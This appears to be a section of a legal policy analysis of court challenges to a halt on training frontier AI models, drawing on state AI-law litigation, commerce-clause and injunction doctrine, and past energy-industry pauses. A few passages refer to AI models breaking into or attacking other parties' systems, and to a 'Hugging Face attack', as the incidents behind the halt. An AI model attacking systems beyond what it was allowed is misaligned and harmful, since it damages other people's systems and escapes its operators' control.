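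Minnesota's law bans technology that turns photographs of real people into realistic nude images, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. Legislators passed it with one vote against, and it became law on May 7. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool generates images, waited until July 27 to sue and until July 29 to ask for emergency relief, three days before the law took effect on August 1.

On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI nudification in *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (2026), because xAI had waited nearly three months and so did not seem to face immediate harm. He denied a preliminary injunction on September 4 for much the same reason. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). AI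 Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free-speech claim.

Frank's view of the delay had recent support from the Eighth Circuit, which hears appeals from Minnesota. In February, the court had refused to block the state's ban on election deepfakes because a legislator had waited 16 months to seek an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

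On October 2, however, the same appeals court blocked the nudification law while xAI's appeal continues. By then, the state had been free to enforce the law for about two months. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. It is therefore unclear whether the judges accepted xAI's denial that it had delayed or thought its free-speech claim was strong.

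An AI company would have less time to delay suing over the Ban Act, since the pause would begin at once. With a state law that takes effect later, the company would be foolish not to sue in the first few weeks.

### Montana's election deepfakes

Montana restricts AI-altered election material in the 60 days before voting begins. The political committee Accountability in State Government sent mailers showing state legislators with pride flags and preferred-pronoun pins they had never worn. Another mailer showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills from a gas pump. Three candidates complained to the state's election regulator, and the committee sued on May 6, 2026.

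Just before the August hearing, the regulator conceded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, from the committee's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The judge held that this did not make the case moot. On September 16 the court granted a preliminary injunction, as AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* recounts. The court found that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint, so it applied strict scrutiny. It accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found that the law was not narrowly tailored to it.

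The injunction protects only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else. The judge cited *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people outside a lawsuit.

### How much the four cases reveal

| State | What the law covers | Test for the speech claim | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
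| California | Publishing a summary of training data | Intermediate scrutiny | In force, with an appeal pending |
| Colorado | Preventing discrimination by AI systems | None chosen | Replaced before any ruling |
| Minnesota | Making nude images of real people | None chosen | Blocked during the appeal |
| Montana | AI-altered election material | Strict scrutiny | Blocked for the plaintiffs only |

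Only the judges in California and Montana chose a test, and each ruled as a lawyer would expect under that test. A third ruling fits this pattern. In January a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law on election deepfakes because it discriminated by content and speaker, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says* (2026).

Three rulings are too few to predict the next one with much confidence. Two of them concern political speech during elections, which gets the strongest First Amendment protection. A compute threshold resembles neither those election laws nor California's disclosure rule. Bernal's order should still concern the government, because he thought xAI might win even under intermediate scrutiny, against a law that requires little more than publishing a web page.

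### Could one state stop training?

States have general authority to protect their residents' health and safety, so a state, unlike Congress, would not have to identify a specific power to order a halt. The free-speech and takings rules that limit Congress also limit states, so companies would sue a state on those grounds too. They would also argue that the halt interfered with interstate commerce or conflicted with federal law.

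The commerce argument rests on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made the argument harder to win. California voters had banned the sale of pork from farms that confine breeding pigs too tightly, including farms in other states. California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' lawsuit, 5 to 4. It rejected their claim that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states.

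Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, takes *Ross* to mean that state laws are generally safe unless they deliberately favor local businesses, so he doubts that commerce claims will succeed against laws such as the RAISE Act. That reading may be a little too confident when applied to a state halt on training, because six of the justices in *Ross* wanted to keep an older balancing test. Under that test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law that treats local and out-of-state businesses equally is still invalid if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

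A company could make a good argument under *Pike* that a state ban on training would impose a large burden for almost no local benefit. If California banned training above 10^25 operations within its borders, a laboratory could run the same job in Nevada, and an uncontrollable model would endanger Californians just as much. California could answer that it may do its share without waiting for other states, and that judges should not second-guess legislators about safety. Bullock points out that in *Pike*, Arizona was trying to help its cantaloupe growers, and the Court distinguished that purpose from safety. The state would probably win, especially since the Court let Minnesota ban plastic milk bottles in *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery Co.* (1981) despite doubts about whether the ban would help the environment.

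The larger problem is that such a law would stop little training. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, but OpenAI trains at a huge site in Abilene, Texas, and Amazon built one for Anthropic in Indiana. xAI's largest data centers are in and around Memphis. Engineers in California can start a training run at any of these sites. A state legislature might therefore try to control training outside the state, and it could write the law in two ways.

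California could forbid anyone to offer its residents a model trained above the threshold, wherever the training took place. *Ross* supports this, since the law would regulate sales within the state, as the pork law did. Losing nearly 40 million potential customers would hurt a company, but it could keep training models for everyone else. A sales ban would also strengthen the free-speech claim against the law, because it would keep Californians from reading existing models' output.

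Or the state could forbid companies based there from training large models anywhere. That would come much closer to directly regulating business in other states, which the majority in *Ross* did not approve. A company could also avoid the ban by moving its headquarters.

Several states could pass matching bans to make it harder for companies to relocate. Congress has to approve some agreements between states, but in *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985) the Supreme Court doubted that similar statutes alone amounted to such an agreement. The plan would still fail if one state with plenty of electricity refused to join.

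### Federal law and the litigation task force

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress has passed no law on training large AI models, so a state halt would currently have little to conflict with. Congress could still pass a law that blocks one. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

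Trump tried to restrain the states himself with an executive order on December 11, 2025. Bullock explains that the order pre-empts no state law, because a president can't do that alone. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to sue over state laws, particularly those that burden interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. Bullock expected the task force to have few good targets. When the department intervened in Colorado, it relied heavily on speech and discrimination claims instead of claims about interstate commerce or conflicts with federal regulations.

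The order's threat to withhold money may matter more. The order directs the Commerce Department, as far as federal law allows, to deny some broadband grants to states with AI laws it considers "onerous". Bullock estimates that more than $21 billion is at stake nationwide. He thinks this could influence poorer rural states, while California and New York could afford to refuse. A state that ordered a halt would surely be among those denied grants, but it could sue on the ground that Congress never made the grants conditional on a state's AI laws.

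If Congress took over AI safety, states might still have some room to act. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until the federal government had a way to dispose of their waste. Federal law leaves radiation safety to federal regulators, but the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Commission* (1983) because the state's stated concern was that the waste problem would make nuclear power expensive and unreliable. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), three of the six justices who upheld a state ban on uranium mining refused to consider whether legislators had really been worried about radiation. A state could similarly defend a limit on data centers as a way to keep electricity affordable.

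States have less room to act when their laws target a foreign country. In 2023 a federal judge blocked Montana's ban on TikTok for overstepping the state's powers and infringing people's rights, as Miller reported in *Federal judge issues preliminary injunction blocking effective date of Montana’s TikTok ban*. The judge thought the state was more interested in China's role in the app than in protecting consumers. A state's halt on AI training would have a better chance of surviving in court if the legislature focused on residents' safety and left competition with China to the federal government.

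### The right to compute

Montana has since moved in the opposite direction with its Right to Compute Act of 2025. Under the act, state and local governments can restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test is essentially strict scrutiny, but a company can invoke it without proving that training is speech.

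Because the act covers only use "for lawful purposes", the state could argue that it no longer protected large training runs if the legislature made them illegal. The legislature could also repeal or override the act, as it can any ordinary statute. The act would therefore do more to stop a county or a state agency from imposing a halt than to stop the legislature. A right written into a state constitution would bind the legislature too. Neither the act nor such a right could block the Ban Act, which would override even a state constitution.

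### Data centers and the power grid

States and cities could restrict data centers instead of training itself. They already decide where large buildings may go, how much water they may draw, and often how soon they can connect to the grid. Courts normally review such decisions leniently, and a rule that covers all data centers would be hard to challenge as a limit on speech.

Voters can sometimes make these decisions themselves. In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), the Supreme Court let an Ohio city require a public vote on every zoning change. But a ballot measure must satisfy the same constitutional rules as any other law. Voters could not, for example, ban data centers owned by out-of-state companies while allowing locally owned ones.

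A pause on new grid connections would also slow construction. Texas has more freedom than most states to impose one, because most of the state has its own grid, which is largely outside the control of federal energy regulators. In other states, a pause that affected interstate transmission lines could conflict with federal law. Under a 2025 Texas law, new users of 75 megawatts or more, including large data centers, generally have to be ready to lose power when the grid runs short. Such an outage would interrupt a training run, but the company could resume it from the last saved copy of the weights.

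A state cannot use electricity rules to favor its own residents either. In *New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Court struck down an order that barred a utility from exporting hydroelectric power so that local customers could buy it more cheaply. A state that connected only data centers serving its own residents would face the same objection.

Limits on construction also fall short of a halt because they don't affect existing data centers. At the chip speed and power use assumed earlier, a 100-megawatt site has about 71,000 chips and can perform 10^25 operations in four days. It could complete about 90 training runs of that size in a year without any new construction. To prevent that, a state would have to shut down a site it had already approved or ban the training itself. Closing the site would give the owner a much better claim to compensation than refusing a permit for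 a new one.

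## How a lawsuit would run, and what happened to earlier pauses

AI developers would have the strongest claim against a national halt, but they might not sue first. A developer hoping for a federal charter after the pause might prefer to let its suppliers fight the regulator. When the federal government halted deepwater oil drilling in 2010, the lead plaintiff challenging the halt was Hornbeck Offshore, a company that ran supply ships for the rigs. A cloud company with idle chips would be in much the same position.

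Customers can sue too, as Legion LegalTech did over the Fable directive. The best customer to bring a case might be a university researcher whose next experiment required fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B, because a judge could see the specific experiment the law had stopped and how little danger that experiment posed. State governments have often sued over executive orders. Texas, for example, could sue over lost tax revenue from data centers, although the Supreme Court has grown wary of states that sue over indirect costs.

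Plaintiffs suing a federal official can usually choose between Washington, their own home district and the place where the main events happened. OpenAI could sue in Washington, in San Francisco or arguably in Abilene, Texas, where it trains models. Appeals from Abilene go to the Fifth Circuit, which has often ruled against federal agencies. If companies chose different courts, they might get conflicting rulings, as Anthropic did. Congress could avoid this by sending every challenge to a single court, as it did in the TikTok law, which required challengers to go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

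### Lost revenue and claimed danger

The modern test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar during training off Southern California, because the noise could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not merely possible as the appeals court had thought, and it lifted the two limits the Navy was contesting. It didn't decide whether the Navy had broken the law, because it thought the need for realistic training clearly outweighed the harm to the groups. An AI company with a good legal argument could therefore still fail to get an injunction if the judge took the government's warnings seriously.

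The company would first have to show that its own harm was irreparable. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana explained that a financial loss does not count if a later payment would fully compensate the plaintiff, but it can count if it is especially hard to calculate. He was persuaded by the contracts customers had already canceled and by the possibility that rigs would leave for other parts of the world. An AI company could make similar claims about lost contracts and researchers moving abroad.

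Judges in Washington have often asked for more than that, such as proof that the loss is severe for a company of the plaintiff's size. Google would struggle to prove this because it could keep earning money from search and advertising. A startup with one large model in training and a year's cash left could prove it much more easily.

A company that proves irreparable harm can still lose if the judge gives more weight to the government's interests. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, though it accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. The judges saw that harm as mainly financial and gave more weight to military purchasing during an active conflict, according to Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. They also found that Anthropic had not shown that the designation was discouraging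 it from speaking.

A free-speech claim would help companies show irreparable harm, because the Supreme Court has said since *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment rights even briefly is an irreparable injury. That would give companies a reason to argue that training is speech even if they thought another claim was stronger. But a free-speech claim does not guarantee an injunction. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring social media companies to verify users' ages. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the order, though he thought the law was probably unconstitutional, because the companies' trade group had not shown that the balance of harms was in its favor.

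Plaintiffs also have to act quickly; a Minnesota judge held xAI's delay against it. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) calls that reasoning odd, since the company faced heavy fines from the day the law took effect.

A judge might look for a compromise, such as letting a company finish training if it kept the weights in secure storage until the case ended. That would protect most of the company's investment and keep the model from the public. But it would not satisfy a government that feared what a model might do during training or testing, and the government could cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence for that fear.

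### Whom an injunction would protect

For about 20 years, a single federal judge could often stop a policy throughout the country. The U.S. Supreme Court largely ended that practice in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025). Three judges had blocked President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, and their injunctions protected even people who had not sued. The justices held, 6 to 3, that such injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave the courts in 1789, but they did not decide whether the order was lawful. A judge may still give the plaintiffs complete relief, but other people can benefit only incidentally.

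The U.S. Supreme Court illustrated this with a neighbor who blasts loud music at night. An order to turn it down helps the whole street, but only the person who sued can enforce it. Similarly, an injunction for OpenAI would let OpenAI resume training but leave Google bound by the halt. A cloud company might win broader relief. If it was injured by losing customers who rented its chips for training, a judge could hardly remedy that without letting those customers train on its machines.

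The ruling left class actions available, and within two weeks a judge in New Hampshire used one to block the citizenship order again. A class must have too many members to join together in an ordinary lawsuit. The few companies developing frontier models would have trouble meeting that requirement, though they could easily sue together. The many businesses that fine-tune large models might qualify as a class.

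Companies could get broader protection by challenging an agency rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) explains that, on the traditional reading, a judge vacates the rule, so it no longer applies to anyone. An injunction, by contrast, limits what officials may do to particular people. Courts have probably vacated tens of thousands of agency actions since 1946.

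In *CASA*, the Court expressly left open whether the act allows this. Crowell & Moring's *APA Relief May Blunt Justices' Universal Injunction Ruling* reports that two judges in Washington ruled within a week that it still does. The firm's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* reports that a later decision applied the same reasoning to temporary relief at the start of a case.

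The Justice Department argues that "set aside" means only that a judge should disregard the rule when deciding the case at hand. Otherwise, it says, challengers can seek out the friendliest judge in the country to block a national policy. A writer in the Yale Journal on Regulation takes a middle position, under which a court may vacate a rule only if nothing narrower would fully protect the plaintiff. That would be bad for AI companies, because a judge could fully protect OpenAI by forbidding officials to enforce the rule against it, and the rule would remain in force for everyone else.

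This dispute would matter for a presidential halt. The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president himself, but challengers can sue the agencies that carry out his orders, as Just Security pointed out after the citizenship ruling. The dispute would matter much less for the Ban Act's pause, which Congress would impose. A judge would have no agency rule to vacate, so each company would probably need its own injunction.

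### Skipped comments and missing reasons

An agency halt that took effect on the day it was announced would skip the usual public comment period. Its defenders would rely on the "good cause" exception, which covers cases where the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

Courts have accepted that argument in some emergencies. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit upheld rules for revoking the licenses of foreign pilots considered a security risk. Officials had issued the rules without taking public comments, 16 months after the September 11 attacks. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government require vaccination for many health workers without taking comments first, because officials had found that acting before the winter flu season would prevent infections. An AI regulator would therefore have a stronger case if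 it identified a specific event expected during the comment period, such as the end of a particular training run. A general warning that AI is advancing quickly would be less convincing, especially if the agency had already waited months after the incident it cited.

Even after a full comment period, an agency must give a reasonable explanation based on the evidence it had when it acted. The Supreme Court developed this requirement in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a case about the Reagan administration's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The administration had concluded that drivers would detach the automatic belts, but it never considered requiring airbags alone. A judge applying this test is supposed to decide only whether the agency considered the important issues and explained its choice, not whether the policy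 is wise.

The 2010 drilling halt failed that test. The Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, killing 11 workers and starting a huge oil spill. On May 28 the Interior Department suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, which stopped work at 33 wells. Its report implied that seven outside engineers had endorsed the suspension, but five of them had not. The report discussed drilling in water deeper than 1,000 feet, while the order applied to water deeper than 500. Feldman also saw no sign that officials had considered suspending only unsafe rigs until they met the new safety rules. He thought they had treated every rig as dangerous because one had failed.

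The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) argued that the judge had ignored the emergency. Oil was still pouring into the Gulf when he ruled, and Congress had authorized suspensions when drilling threatened serious harm. That is a fair criticism of how he weighed the public interest, but it does not excuse the department's failure to explain the depth limit.

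An agency ordering an AI halt would have better evidence, in some respects, than the Interior Department had. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models after OpenAI's, so officials could show that the problem went beyond one company. But like the department, they would have to justify their threshold, explaining why training should stop at 10^25 operations if the incidents all involved much larger models. They would also have to explain why they had not tried stricter isolation or suspended individual companies.

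Procedural claims have limited value to a company that wants a permanent victory. An agency that loses because it skipped public comments can take them and reissue the rule, and one that gave poor reasons can write better ones. Judges sometimes leave a defective rule in force while the agency fixes it. Procedural claims also would not work against every kind of halt. Commerce officials using export controls are exempt from most of these requirements. Congress does not have to take comments or explain its reasons for a statute, so challengers to the Ban Act's pause would have to rely on the Constitution.

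### Stays and the emergency docket

If a company won an injunction, the government would immediately ask for a stay, an order that suspends the ruling during the appeal. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the party asking for a stay must make a strong showing that it will probably win, and show that it will suffer irreparable harm without one. Judges also consider harm to the other side and the public interest. An appeals court can order a brief administrative stay while it considers the request, so the company might have to stop training again the same day it won.

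The government can prove irreparable harm more easily than a company can. In *CASA*, the Supreme Court repeated Roberts's statement that a state suffers this harm whenever a court stops it from enforcing its laws. Lawyers defending the Ban Act would make the same argument about an act of Congress. The dispute over a stay would then mostly be about which side was likely to win the case.

The losing side could then go to the Supreme Court's emergency docket, which handles urgent requests before the justices have heard a full appeal. Granting a request takes five votes. The justices usually decide from written arguments, often within weeks, and may give no reasons. In 2025 the Trump administration won most of its emergency requests.

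The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021 to make millions of small companies report who owned them, shows how confusing this process can be for businesses. On December 3, 2024, a federal judge in Texas blocked the law nationwide because he thought it exceeded Congress's powers. An appeals court stayed his order on December 23, but a different panel of the same court canceled the stay three days later. The Supreme Court then suspended the judge's order on January 23, 2025. A laboratory facing the same sequence of rulings on an AI pause would have had to stop and restart its chips repeatedly.

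If the president opposed the Ban Act, the Justice Department, which normally decides whether to appeal, could accept an injunction against it without appealing or seeking a stay. House leaders could hire lawyers to defend the act, but they might not be able to appeal on their own. In *Virginia House of Delegates v. Bethune-Hill* (2019), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of Virginia's legislature lacked standing to continue an appeal after the state's attorney general gave up. A single judge could therefore block enforcement against the largest companies, even if Congress had passed the law over a veto.

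### Two timelines

Two disputes over presidential orders suggest how long a lawsuit might take. A trial court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills after 21 days. An appeals court stayed that ruling a day later, and the Supreme Court ended the seizure on day 55. Trump announced his worldwide tariffs on April 2, 2025, and a trade court ruled against them 56 days later. Stays let the government keep collecting the tariffs until the Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources* on day 324, even though the Court had taken that case before the appeals court ruled.

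Challenges to statutes have generally taken longer. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law 268 days after it was signed, with only one lower court involved and a deadline approaching. It decided the main challenge to the 2010 health insurance law 828 days after that law was signed.

The table gives rough estimates for an AI halt, counted from the day the halt begins. The estimates assume that companies sue immediately and that the government appeals.

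| Stage | Halt ordered by the president and carried out by an agency | Halt imposed by statute |
|---|---|---|
| First lawsuits | Weeks 1 to 2 | Weeks 1 to 2 |
| First ruling on an injunction | Weeks 3 to 8 | Weeks 4 to 14 |
| Appeals court decides on a stay | Weeks 4 to 10 | Weeks 5 to 16 |
| Supreme Court decides an emergency request | Months 2 to 5 | Months 3 to 6 |
| Supreme Court's final ruling | Months 2 to 11 | Months 9 to 27 |

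A presidential halt could therefore end within one or two months if the first judge blocked it and no higher court intervened. If a higher court put the judge's order on hold, the halt might last most of a year, even if it turned out to be illegal. The statute would probably stay in force longer. A judge could not strike it down because an official had skipped a step, and would need evidence about speech, danger and the industry before deciding the constitutional claims. Higher courts would also be more reluctant to leave an act of Congress suspended than a presidential order. If the government defended the law vigorously, nine months is a realistic minimum for how long it would stay in force.

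### Six earlier pauses

Executive officials ordered all six of the earlier pauses in the energy industry. The pauses therefore help test the estimates for a presidential halt, but they provide little evidence about the estimates for a statute.

| What the government paused | Date ordered and legal basis | First ruling against it | Main grounds | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater drilling | May 28, 2010; Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act | June 22, 2010 (25 days) | Poor explanation | Interior issued a new order July 12 and lifted it October 12 |
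| New oil and gas leases on federal land and water | January 27, 2021; executive order | June 15, 2021 (139 days) | Leasing laws, poor explanation, no public comment | An appeals court threw out the injunction in August 2022, and the judge issued a narrower one the next day |
| Approvals of natural gas exports to many countries | January 26, 2024; Natural Gas Act | July 1, 2024 (157 days) | Export law, poor explanation | President Trump ended the pause in January 2025 |
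| Federal leases and permits for wind farms | January 20, 2025; presidential memorandum | December 8, 2025 (322 days) | Poor explanation, duty to decide applications | The judge vacated the permit freeze for everyone |
| Construction of Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island | August 22, 2025; Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act | September 22, 2025 (31 days) | Poor explanation | Work resumed |
| Construction of five offshore wind farms | December 22, 2025; Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act | January 12, 2026 (21 days) | Poor explanation | All five had won injunctions by February 2 |

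The three orders that stopped work already under way lasted 21 to 31 days before a judge ruled against them. The three that only withheld new leases or approvals lasted 139 to 322 days, partly because the states that challenged them waited 55 to 105 days to sue. But judges also move faster when ships and crews are idle. An AI halt would interrupt training runs in progress, so the first group is the better guide, and it fits the estimate of three to eight weeks.

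Officials lost all six of these first rulings mostly because they had not explained their decisions. The 2025 wind freeze was the clearest example. The agencies admitted that they had considered nothing except the president's instruction, Joselow reported in *Federal Judge Finds Trump's Halt on Wind Energy Is Illegal*. Judge Patti Saris held that the lack of an end date was a separate reason to strike down the freeze, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Wins for Offshore Wind* (2025). She also concluded that *CASA* did not stop her from vacating it. The ruling applied nationally, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Spin Doctor* (2025) noted. An executive order that copied the Ban Act's open-ended pause would invite the same objection.

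The two sets of stop-work orders are the most relevant to AI because the government said it was protecting national security. Revolution Wind was about 80 percent complete, and its developer said the stoppage was costing more than $2 million a day. Judge Royce Lamberth let construction resume because he found the government's reasons inadequate. In December the Interior Department ordered five projects to stop work, citing classified reports about the risks, including interference with radar. Judges ruled against it in every case. In the Vineyard Wind case, Judge Brian Murphy questioned why the company could keep running its finished turbines but not build more, if running turbines was the danger. An AI company could ask a similar question about a halt that left existing models on sale.

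The government would have some good arguments that an AI case differs from the wind farm cases. Federal agencies, including the military, had reviewed the wind farms for years before approving them, so the stop-work orders contradicted the government's earlier findings. Nobody in the government has approved the training of GPT-6 Astra's successor. The AI companies have also admitted that their models attacked other people's systems, whereas no wind farm had prevented radar from detecting an approaching enemy.

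The six losses also make the government look weaker than it is. These pauses are well known partly because someone sued and won. In October 2014 the government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous, and the pause lasted three years. Researchers had little basis to sue because the government was withholding its own money. Even the 2021 leasing pause had a mixed record in court, since a federal judge in Wyoming upheld the postponement of some lease sales in 2022.

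Winning the first ruling also helped the plaintiffs less than the table suggests. The gas-export ruling did not order the Energy Department to decide any application by a particular date. The drilling companies gained even less. Southwick (2013), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, recounts that Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced on the day of the injunction that he would issue a new order. A few days later, one of his officials told the industry the same thing at a meeting, where an executive understood that restarting drilling would waste money.

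Salazar's second order arrived 20 days after the injunction. It matched the first in scope and substance but had fuller reasons and more evidence. Feldman later held the department in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal costs, but the appeals court reversed him because his injunction had barred the department from enforcing the first order, not from issuing a second. By then the companies' lawsuit was moot. The drilling halt lasted 137 days in all, apart from a gap in which hardly anyone could afford to drill.

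AI companies could make much better use of such a gap than drilling companies could. A drilling company has to bring back rigs and crews, while a laboratory that has kept its chips can resume from a saved copy of the weights within hours. With 100,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier, the laboratory could perform about 7 × 10^25 operations in 20 days, seven times the Ban Act's threshold. The government would therefore need its second order ready before the judge ruled on the first.
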